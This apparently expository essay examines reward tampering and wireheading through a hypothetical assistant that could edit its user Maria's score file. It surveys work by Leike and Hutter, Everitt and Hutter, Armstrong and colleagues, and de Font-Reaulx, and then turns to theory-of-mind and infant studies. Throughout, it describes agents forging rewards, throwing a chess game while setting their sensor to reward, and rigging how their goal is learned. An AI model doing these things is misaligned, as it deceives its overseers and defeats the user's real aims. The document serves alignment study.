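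Leike and Hutter worked out the second method for AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, and called it the dogmatic prior. They start from any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, that a computer could follow. They then add the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but that the reward is 0 forever from its first departure onwards. They call this outcome hell. The hell hypothesis gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01, and AIXI's ordinary hypotheses together get the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from the policy is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so.

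An agent that always follows the policy never learns that the hell hypothesis is false, because that hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary ones as long as the agent obeys. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability the agent assigns to hell does not change.

If a designer chose the policy "write reports and leave the file alone", AIXI would leave the file alone. But the proof also works for a bad policy such as "ignore Maria". Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative" because they show that a bad prior can lock in any behavior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never learns to act optimally. One remedy Leike and Hutter mention is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. In Maria's office, this would recreate the original problem,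 because an assistant that explores for its own sake will eventually try editing the file.

Certainty also makes an agent worse at its job. An interviewer on Hear This Idea gave the example of a video game in which the goal is to reach a star that has always been on the right of the screen. An agent that has become sure it is rewarded for going right will fail when the star appears on the left, while an agent that is still unsure tries one option and corrects itself. An assistant that is certain its reward tracks Maria's satisfaction can't find out that Maria has changed jobs and her successor does the scoring. If it also rules out equipment faults, it will conclude from a file stuck at 3 that Maria has been annoyed for weeks.

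### What causes a reward and what it is evidence of

All of these calculations treat the two hypotheses as rival claims about what produces the reward. On that reading, the file hypothesis is true, because changing the file changes the reward without changing Maria's feeling. A prior of a million to one for the person hypothesis then strongly favors a false claim, and the four trials in the table correct it.

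A better informed assistant could avoid the mistake by believing that the file reports Maria's satisfaction unless she slips or somebody alters it. Cohen doesn't discuss this refined person hypothesis, but it follows naturally from his set-up. It predicts that the reward will match the file in every case, including slips and edits, so neither a slip nor a test with a sheet of paper counts against it. The assistant would treat Maria's mistyped 3 as evidence about her typing and wouldn't change its view of its goal.

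Unfortunately, the refined hypothesis also predicts that a file altered to show 10 will bring a reward of 10. Suppose the assistant can either write a careful report, which would leave Maria's satisfaction at 8 and bring a reward of 8, or write a careless one and edit the file, which would leave her satisfaction at 2 and bring a reward of 10. If it picks the action with the highest predicted reward, it will edit the file, even though it correctly believes that the reward was meant to give it information about Maria. The simple person hypothesis prevented this only because it falsely predicted that editing the file wouldn't raise the reward.

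A person-favouring prior therefore helps only if the learner's objective is defined on the person's satisfaction and the reward serves as evidence about it, though this is again an inference and not something Cohen states. Maria's satisfaction is a hidden variable, which the assistant has to infer because it never observes it directly. If h is her satisfaction, r the reward and a an action, the assistant should choose the action that maximises the expected value of h given a, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would maximise the expected value of r given a. On an ordinary day, the assistant would choose the same report under either rule.

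Objectives of this kind have been part of the debate over wireheading for years. Wireheading means an agent feeding itself reward, and the name comes from experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use an imaginary device that let them rewrite their own observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives examples of agents that would not use the device, because their goals refer to the world as they model it. He gives the same explanation for not being a meth addict.

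In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that the programmer of an agent with a goal about the world must write that goal by hand, in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world. That is hard for a vague aim like making people happy, and harder still if the picture is spread over the weights of a neural network. Rewards are easy to give, so Everitt and Hutter looked for an agent that would learn its goal from rewards and then pursue that goal.

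### Value reinforcement learning

In Everitt and Hutter's set-up, the agent takes an action that leads to some state of the world. A person, whom they call the principal, judges the state by a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. This number is the inner reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, which is the inner reward after it has passed through a "self-delusion function". When nobody has interfered, this function returns the number unchanged. If Maria's assistant rigs the file to show 10, the function returns 10 whatever Maria thinks.

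The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is about which states an action will lead to and which rewards the agent will observe there. The second, C, is a prior over utility functions, each of which represents what the principal's goal might be. When the agent receives a reward, it discards every utility function that doesn't assign exactly that number to the current state, then uses the remaining ones to value the state.

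Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent using this procedure as it stands behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. If the assistant rigs the file and receives a 10, it keeps only the goals that rate the present situation at 10, so it rates the situation at 10 as well. It foresees this when it plans, so it rigs the file. An agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal can therefore still tamper if it accepts forged evidence as readily as genuine evidence.

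In their chess example, the agent assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth +1. It can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0. Without a constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1. A loss with a reward of 1 is consistent only with the less likely goal, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth +1 and counts the loss as a success.

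To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict what the agent may do. B gives the probability that the agent will actually receive each reward in a given state, and C gives the probability that it would receive each reward if rewards accurately reflected the goal. The agent may take an action only if B and C are the same in every state the action might lead to. For the rigged file, B gives a reward of 10 a probability of nearly 1. C gives it a much lower probability because, under most of the goals the assistant considers possible, a careless report wouldn't earn a 10. The assistant therefore may not rig the file. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or recognise them in advance.

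Under this constraint, no permitted action can shift the agent's expected belief about the goal, though what it observes afterwards can. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing some should, and tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's own eyes. The value of an action then reduces to

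V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

with the sum running over all states s and all utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the agent plays properly.

They also built a toy version with twenty states, four kinds of sensor condition and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose the condition in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent worked out its prior over goals from two states in which the designers knew the sensor was accurate, and under most settings it could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

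The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and it assumes that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered. How to build a large system that meets this assumption remains an open problem. Everitt and Hutter's formula also implies a more basic objection in Maria's case, which they don't raise. They assume that observed and inner rewards differ only when the agent deliberately makes them differ. If Maria is delighted but types 3 by accident, the goal "satisfy Maria" assigns an 8 to a state that brought a 3, so the agent permanently discards that goal, however strong its prior.

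The repair would be a model of how the observed reward depends on the inner one, including slips and edits, and the refined person hypothesis supplies one. Everitt and Hutter write that an agent with a correct model of this kind could aim at the inner reward directly, which would probably solve the whole problem. They fear the model will be too hard to specify, because the designer would have to recognise tampering inside the agent's own opaque picture of the world. A system that had learned how keyboards, files and people work might already contain much of the model, but it is unclear whether designers could find it there and rely on it.

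### A prior over goals

Value reinforcement learning also shows that a person-favouring prior belongs on what the goal is, which leaves the assistant free to know that the file delivers the reward. One possible utility function equals the observed reward, whatever produced it. Everitt and Hutter note in an appendix that this function always fits the data, with or without tampering, and that an agent that adopted it would endorse tampering. They suggest that the function's prior weight may be small enough never to matter.

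The assistant can give some probability to the goal of raising the number in the file and still have reason not to edit it. Suppose it writes a good report, earns an 8, and considers changing the 8 to a 10. If its goal is the number in the file, the edit gains 2 points. If its goal is Maria's satisfaction, the edit loses perhaps half a point on average, because she may find out and because the assistant spoils its own record of what she likes. Even if the assistant gives the file goal a probability of one in ten, the edit gains 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it should leave the file alone. Counting more days ahead multiplies both figures equally, so the decision stays the same. Editing the file as an experiment wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm where the reward comes from, which the assistant already knows.

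This calculation is inferred from their framework, and it assumes that both goals are scored on the same scale and that Maria minds the edit. Under those assumptions, a ten-to-one prior over goals has more effect than a million-to-one prior over causes.

But the assistant must not be able to choose its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while they pursue it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10, and medicine brings a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Maria's assistant could do the same if it could decide whether her satisfaction or her easygoing manager's counted.

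Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can shift its expected belief about the goal. They show that an agent can still exploit such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, the agent is rewarded if that side wins, and it can reverse the reward before the toss. If it does, a White win and a Black win each still have a probability of one half of being the goal, so the expected belief hasn't moved. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's constraint is stricter because it has to hold in each state separately, so the example doesn't refute their theorem, but it does show a risk in extending the method to long sequences of actions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend the stronger requirement that the goal depend only on facts about the world that the agent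 can't alter. Under this requirement, the assistant can change how satisfied Maria is, but not whether her satisfaction is the goal.

### Reward as a kind of perception

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reaches a similar structure in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a symposium talk. Reinforcement learning is a leading model of how brains learn what to pursue, and the talk is about what corresponds to the reward in people and animals. On this account, a reward must be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, since it drives learning from the start, and it must also be what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve. Inborn signals for food, sex and injury can meet the first requirement. But if they were also the target, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that sets them off, and people regard such behaviour, compulsive scrolling for example, as something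 gone wrong. Acquired goals such as raising happy children make better targets, but a creature has to learn them, and explaining how it does so requires another target.

De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which is the target of the estimate, and compares this to sight. Light from a distant object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal updates a creature's estimate of value, but the estimate is not about the signal. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning how it works. Other information can also correct the estimate, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

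In the mathematical version, an unknown parameter θ determines how much basic value each step has. The agent starts with a prior over θ, updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and acts on its current estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward signal is always accurate. An agent that treats the signal as evidence about value has no reason to tamper with it, since tampering would only mislead the agent about the value it is pursuing. Commenting online as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx adds that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it may later discover that it was wrong about what is valuable.

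An ordinary learning algorithm treats a reward as a number and does the same thing with it whether or not anyone calls it evidence. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that agents of this kind could learn by ordinary methods. De Font-Reaulx shows that a standard update rule, which raises or lowers the estimated value of a situation after each new reward, will find the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the real value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Tampering produces such a signal. If an agent gets a reward of 10 by editing a file, the standard rule will raise its estimate of the value of editing files. To discount the 10, the agent needs a model of where its signals come from and has to consult that model before it learns from them.

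De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what basic value is. It is whatever quantity plays the guiding role in a particular mind, and the talk gives the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness whether or not it exists. So for some possible agent, the basic value could be the number in a file, and that agent would edit the file without deceiving itself. Evidentialism describes how a reward could be about something beyond itself, but a person-favouring prior would still have to specify that this something is a person's experience.

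### The tree and the retina

The same gap appears in philosophy of mind as the problem of distal content, from which Cohen took his vocabulary. Schulte (2018) argues in *Perceiving the World Outside* that any theory that starts from a perception's input will find it hard to explain why perceptions represent outside objects and not light waves or images on the retina. When someone sees a tree, their brain state correlates with the tree, but it correlates more reliably with a tree-shaped image on the retina, which a good painting can also produce. If a brain state represented whatever it tracks best, this one would represent the retinal image. The rewards in Maria's office track her file better than her mood for the same reason.

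Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, trace this error and several others to theories that rely on information alone. They think a theory must also consider function, or what a state is for. Applied to rewards, this would mean asking what the signal is for, and Maria's scores seem to be for telling the assistant how she feels. But Schulte argues that even Karen Neander's theory, the most sophisticated of the input-oriented theories, still has trouble with distance, although it does appeal to function. The visual system has the function of responding to trees, which it does by responding to images on the retina. The program that reads Maria's file likewise has the function of reading the file.

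One proposed way out relies on perceptual constancy. A friend who walks away makes a smaller and smaller image on the retina, yet seems to stay the same height. The visual system combines changing inputs into an estimate of something that doesn't change, which is a reason to think the estimate is about the friend rather than the image. Critics doubt that this settles the matter for perception, but if the parallel holds, it suggests that the assistant would need a single estimate of Maria's satisfaction that predicts several things she does. On a good day, she types 8, thanks the assistant, and forwards the report without changing a word, and the estimate predicts all three. An edit to the file changes only the score and doesn't make her thank the assistant.

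## Inferring what people feel from what they do

Maria's colleagues can usually tell whether she liked a report, although none of them can open her score file. They watch what she does and ask what she would have to want, believe or feel to behave that way. Psychologists have turned this reasoning into mathematical models and tested them against people's judgements. The assistant still lacks a single estimate of Maria's satisfaction that predicts both her scores and her other behaviour, and a model of this kind could provide one.

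### Planning in reverse

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, describe a student who leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. From his door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought he would find it behind the building. They can't have inferred this just from where he went, because the Mexican truck never appears.

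They seem to rely on a rough idea of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. A student who hoped for the Mexican truck, with Korean food as his second choice, would make exactly the trip they saw. Inverse planning means working back in this way from an action to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. Bayes' rule turns it into a calculation:

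P(beliefs, desires | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires, situation) × P(beliefs, desires | situation)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of certain beliefs and desires once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act this way in this situation. The last term is the prior, the probability of those beliefs and desires before the person does anything. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every combination of beliefs and desires, then scales the results to add up to 1.

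Baker and colleagues split the likelihood into what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and what he does next. They also allow for mistakes by having the student pick an action with probability proportional to e^(β × u). The action's expected utility, u, is how much he wants the likely result minus the effort of getting it, and β measures how reliably he picks the best option. At β = 2.5, which best fitted people's judgements in the team's first experiment, he chooses the better of two actions about 92% of the time if their utilities differ by 1.

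### How closely the models match people

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had tested a simpler version on short animations of dots moving through mazes. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Their models assumed that an alien knows its whole maze, so they had to infer only its goal. In the first experiment, 16 people guessed an alien's goal while it was still on its way. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people predicted which route an alien would take from a new starting place.

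Three of the models used inverse planning with different priors over goals. The fourth used a simple rule, that the alien probably wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal while moving | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
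| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The cue did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because an alien on a direct route is usually moving towards its goal. It failed when the earlier part of the route mattered. In one example, an alien walked round a wall that had a gap in it, then took a few steps that would suit either goal A or goal B. People rated A nearly twice as likely, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap, but the ratings predicted from the cue were about equal. In the third experiment the cue did poorly, and so did the model with changing goals, which had done best in the first two. A model therefore needed the right kinds of goal in its prior as well as planning in reverse.

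The food-truck study added beliefs by having sixteen people rate both the student's desires and his original beliefs in 73 scenarios. The full model's predictions had a correlation with these ratings of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 and about zero in a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, and to 0.75 and 0.10 in a version with no penalty for walking. A set of motion cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77) but the desire ratings less well (0.62).

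However, the researchers had to fit ten weights to make the cues work in this experiment, and 48 new ones for the next. The next experiment showed 176 people only someone's path and asked them to work out where three hidden food carts stood. The full model reached 0.91, and no other model exceeded 0.63. Baker and colleagues had left five scenarios out of the first analysis because they showed behaviour that a rational agent wouldn't produce, so the results apply to rational behaviour.

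### Costs and rewards

The student's walk round the building was informative because walking takes effort. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, build a general theory on this point. They propose that from a young age people expect others to choose whatever has the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost

An observer who knows an action's cost can infer something about its reward, and vice versa. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, then choose cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had taken each food once, yet the children concluded that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet much preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally.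 Asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* reports that a model that infers costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than one that infers only goals.

By this reasoning, Maria's score is weak evidence of how strongly she feels, because typing an 8 takes no more effort than typing a 3. If she spends ten minutes writing about what she liked, the assistant can infer much more, but her silence on a busy day is little evidence of anything. Even two-year-olds seem to take effort into account. When two puppets refused to help with a toy, toddlers judged the one that found the toy difficult to be nicer than the one that found it easy.

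One action can fit several combinations of cost and reward, since people sometimes enjoy the effort and don't care about the result. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think observers choose among these combinations using a prior that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. An assistant without this prior could suppose that Maria types high numbers because she likes typing them.

### From wants to feelings

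Models of emotion inference include feelings as well as beliefs and desires. In the model from *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015), an event causes a feeling, and the feeling causes a facial expression, words and further actions. The feeling is a hidden variable, which an observer can estimate from the event, from the feeling's effects, or from both.

To find out which features of an event people use to infer emotions, the team had 100 people watch a cartoon character spin a wheel with three cash prizes and rate how he felt on eight scales, such as happy, angry and disappointed. Three of the seven features they tested predicted the ratings: the amount he won, how far it was above or below the wheel's average payout, and the size of that difference regardless of direction. People therefore expected $60 to please him more on a wheel that pays $40 on average than on one that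 pays $80. A single dimension from bad to good accounted for 59% of the variation in the eight ratings, although a game this simple gives little opportunity for complicated emotions.

In the second experiment, 122 people saw the character's feelings but not his prize, and judged which prize he had won. The model from the first experiment, reversed with Bayes' rule, closely matched their answers. The last two experiments combined the prize with a facial expression or a remark. A Bayesian combination of the clues fitted people's judgements better than a rule that used only one clue.

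The character at the wheel makes no choices, so the model predicts that everyone who wins the same prize on the same wheel will feel the same. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, used a game from a British television show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it; if one steals, that player takes everything; if both steal, they get nothing. Their model first applies inverse planning to a player's choice to infer what the player wants and expects. It then compares the result with those wants and expectations, and uses the comparison to predict 20 emotions, including relief, envy and guilt.

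The model could match observers' predictions of all 20 emotions only when it allowed players to care about fairness and reputation as well as money. These social motives affected the predictions for nearly every emotion. A player who cares only about money has no reason to feel guilty after stealing the whole pot. Similarly, an assistant that assumes Maria cares only about accurate figures won't be able to explain why a correct report that embarrasses a colleague upsets her.

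Both teams measured how closely the model agreed with observers. Houlihan and colleagues state that they did not test whether observers were right about the players' feelings, and people make systematic errors about emotions in some situations. A model that agreed with all of Maria's colleagues could therefore share their mistakes about her.

### Maria's score and her frown

Suppose the assistant can see Maria through her webcam. Before she scores Wednesday's report, it gives a probability of 0.6 to her being pleased and 0.4 to her being only polite. She gives a high score with probability 0.9 if she is pleased and 0.3 if she is only polite. When the high score arrives, the assistant calculates

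P(pleased | high score) = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

Then Maria frowns at the second page. She does this with probability 0.1 if she is pleased and 0.6 if she is only polite, so

P(pleased | high score, frown) = (0.82 × 0.1) ÷ (0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

The assistant now thinks it more likely that she was being polite, although the score in the file is still high. This calculation is valid only if the score and the frown are connected only through her feeling. It would be wrong if, say, entering a high score opened a pop-up that made her frown.

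If the assistant had written the high score into the file itself, the score would have been equally likely whether or not Maria was pleased, so its estimate would have stayed at 0.6. An assistant that understands where the score came from can't convince itself that she is happier by forging it. It would still need to predict how she would feel about the forgery. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) listed hypothetical reasoning about emotions among the problems for future models, and Houlihan's model has since handled hypothetical outcomes in the one game it covers.

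The estimate also predicts what Maria will do next. If she forwards a report unchanged with probability 0.8 when she is pleased and 0.2 when she isn't, the frown lowers the chance that she will forward this one from 0.69 to 0.46. A hypothesis that mentions only the file doesn't predict frowns or forwarding. Under that hypothesis, the connection between Maria's scores and her face is either an accident or needs a separate rule.

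Suppose one model in the example connects score and frown through Maria's feeling, while another gets the overall frequency of each right but treats them as unrelated. Over 100 reports, the evidence will typically favour the connected model by about 200 to 1. Ordinary days left the odds between the person and record hypotheses unchanged when the assistant had only rewards to explain, but they become informative once it also has to explain Maria's face.

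This is an inference from the psychologists' models. The evidence favours the claim that Maria has feelings and that her scores depend on them, but it doesn't show that her feelings are the goal. The practical benefit is that an assistant predicting Maria already needs a variable for her satisfaction, so a person-favouring prior can attach the goal to that variable without having to build one.

### What a coat on a chair tells us

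People often infer an action from an object, and a state of mind from the action. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, describes a hiker who is losing the trail and finds a small stack of rocks. Rocks don't normally end up stacked on their own, so the hiker realises that someone was there. The hiker can also work out how the person built the stack and guess that they wanted to show where the trail continues. A coat over a chair or a hat on a seat leads to the same kind of inferences. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, model cases like a chewed pencil, which suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door, which suggests that someone left in a hurry.

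The number on Maria's screen can be evidence in the same way, because she typed 8 when the report satisfied her. On this view, the number and her satisfaction are parts of one explanation, not competing explanations. A hat on a seat shows that its owner intends to come back, but a stranger can't make anyone intend to return by putting a hat on the next seat. Likewise, changing the number on the screen wouldn't please Maria.

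Observers still have to decide which objects are traces. Lopez-Brau makes this the first step, because otherwise people would have to reason about an agent behind every object they saw. The instructions in the maze experiments called the dots aliens, so participants did not have to decide whether an agent was involved. For cases without instructions, Baker and colleagues sketch a model with two levels. At the upper level, observers weigh whether an intentional agent or an inanimate object produced a movement, and at the lower level they weigh particular goals or physical causes. A person-favouring prior could have the same structure. It would put most of the weight on people at the upper level, and observers would choose between Maria's possible experiences at the lower one.

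### What behaviour leaves open

Different values can produce the same behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he made a mistake, but his behaviour alone doesn't show this. More generally, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour. Complicated goals fit best, because a long enough list of stops can reproduce any path exactly, so their model gives such goals a lower prior. Similarly, Maria's 8 might mean that she liked the report, or that she hadn't read it and wanted to go home.

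An observer can also mistake a means for an end. When Miriam gets a flu shot, an agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when in fact she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value as its worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and the shot cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The shot is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, and it would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

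An assistant that watched Maria enter scores could make the same mistake and conclude that she likes having high numbers in her file. She enters the scores so that the next report will be better. If the assistant understood this, it could also infer that she would object to a forged score, even though she has never had to object to one. People make such inferences easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

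All these models assume that people act more or less rationally, which isn't always true. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present their model as an account of how people think others act, and point out that utility theory fails to predict what people do in many economic situations. Baker and colleagues suggest that our intuitions "over-attribute rationality to ourselves and others". The parameter β allows for random mistakes but not consistent habits. If Maria gives everything a 6 on Friday afternoons because she is tired, a model that doesn't include this habit will infer every week that Friday's report disappointed her.

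### Machines that model other agents

The psychologists wrote their models of planning by hand, and exact planning quickly becomes too hard to compute in larger worlds. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict what simulated agents would do, from observations of them moving around small grids. One part summarises an agent's past behaviour, another its current behaviour, and a third predicts its next moves. Training on a population of agents gave the network the equivalent of a prior, which it could adjust after a few observations of a new agent. It learned to predict agents that acted on false beliefs, and it passed a version of the Sally and Anne test. But its prior suited the kind of agent it had trained on, so an assistant that learned about people from simulated office workers might be wrong about Maria.

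Whatever ToMnet learned about beliefs is spread through its internal numbers, where researchers can't easily find or change it. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with separate outputs for beliefs and desires, which it must use, along with the path so far, to predict where a pedestrian is going. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly believe some are closed. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's desires in the network, the predicted destinations shifted to places of the matching type. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs also lowered the predicted probability of the pedestrian going there, though in a less orderly way.

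The network predicted destinations better than one that saw only the current path, and about as well as one that had the same training but no editable beliefs and desires. The team used Bayesian inverse planning as an approximate upper limit on performance. It does very well here because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as the method assumes.

Language models can answer questions about beliefs and feelings without any of this machinery. Doering and colleagues cite mixed results from tests between 2022 and 2024, but the models tested are now far out of date. They also object that, however well a language model predicts in words where someone will go, by default it has no separate belief that a researcher could change to see what else changes.

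The team worked in simulation because real data contain no labels for what people believe or want. Without labels, they write, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned "a behavioral correlate". Maria's assistant would have the same problem. Its closest substitute for a label of her satisfaction is the score she types, and a network trained to predict that score could do so accurately even if its "satisfaction" output didn't represent how satisfied she is.

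## How infants tell agents from objects

Within their first year, infants begin to treat some things as agents, which act to achieve goals, and others as objects. They do this without being told which moving things are agents, whereas adults in the maze experiments were told in the instructions. If people start life with anything like a person-favouring prior, it should show up in how infants make this distinction.

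### What a long look means

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look at events. In a habituation study, an infant watches similar events repeatedly until interest fades. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023), this phase ended when an infant's looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half or less of that over the first three. The infant then sees two new events, each with a different change. A trial ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds, and the experimenter timing the infant can't see the screen. The method relies on what Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe as infants' natural tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

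A difference in looking time shows that a group of infants, on average, tells two events apart, but not why. They might find one movement livelier, so a study needs control conditions that keep the movement and remove the feature thought to matter. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because the infants may have had no expectation or may not have followed the display.

Looking times also can't be converted into odds. An infant who looks five seconds longer could have had a prior of two to one or a million to one, so these studies can't show whether the human bias is as strong as Maria's assistant would need.

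### Goals, costs and hidden hands

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the circle jumped as before than when it went straight across. The straight path was new to them, so they should have looked longer at it if they had been following only the movement. Infants who had first seen the jumps without a barrier didn't show this pattern. Gergely and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its action is a rational way to get there. Liu (2020), in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, summarises experiments that found the same expectation in six-month-olds, who looked longer when a character jumped much higher than a low barrier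 required.

In Amanda Woodward's 1998 test, an actor repeatedly reached for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places, and the actor reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, which was now where the first had been. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy, as if they had expected the reach to follow the first toy. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead of a hand.

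By ten months, infants can also work out how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants a character that jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character then chose between the two targets with no barriers in the way. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. The pattern was the same with ramps of different steepness (30.9 against 27.1 seconds) and gaps of different widths (23.1 against 17.5). The character had approached both targets equally often, so the infants couldn't have relied on counting its approaches.

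Each of these experiments had only 24 to 32 infants, and none would be very convincing alone. But all three support the same conclusion, and the team specified its predictions for the last two in advance. The infants' inference is a simple case of inverse planning.

Infants can recognise something as an agent even if it stays in one place. In 1998, Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar furry object and tested whether they would look where it turned, as they do with people. The infants did so if the object had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed in response to their behaviour. Beier and Carey (2013) found that infants can also detect this responsiveness by watching an exchange between two others, apparently through a separate mechanism that depends more on context.

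Infants expect an object that seems to start moving by itself to have something inside. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) reports that when a furry or feathered object turned out to be hollow, ten-month-olds looked longer if it had moved by itself than if a person had moved it in exactly the same way.

In the experiment closest to Maria's case, the agent is out of sight. Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Susan Carey (2005) showed infants of 10 and 12 months a beanbag that flew onto a stage from behind a wall. A hand then appeared on either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side. Infants looked longer when it appeared on the opposite side, which suggests that they had already inferred a thrower and had some idea where the thrower was. They showed no such difference when a toy train appeared instead of a hand. They also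 didn't infer a hidden agent when the flying object was a puppet they had earlier seen move by itself.

### Which cues reach the assistant

When Maria's score arrives through a file, most of what infants respond to is missing.

| Cue | When a score arrives through a file |
|---|---|
| Self-started motion | Ambiguous. The number changes while the assistant does nothing, but automatic processes change files too. |
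| Response in turn | Present. A score follows every report, though it would also follow if a program did the scoring. |
| Efficient pursuit of a goal | Absent. A number takes no route and avoids no obstacle. |
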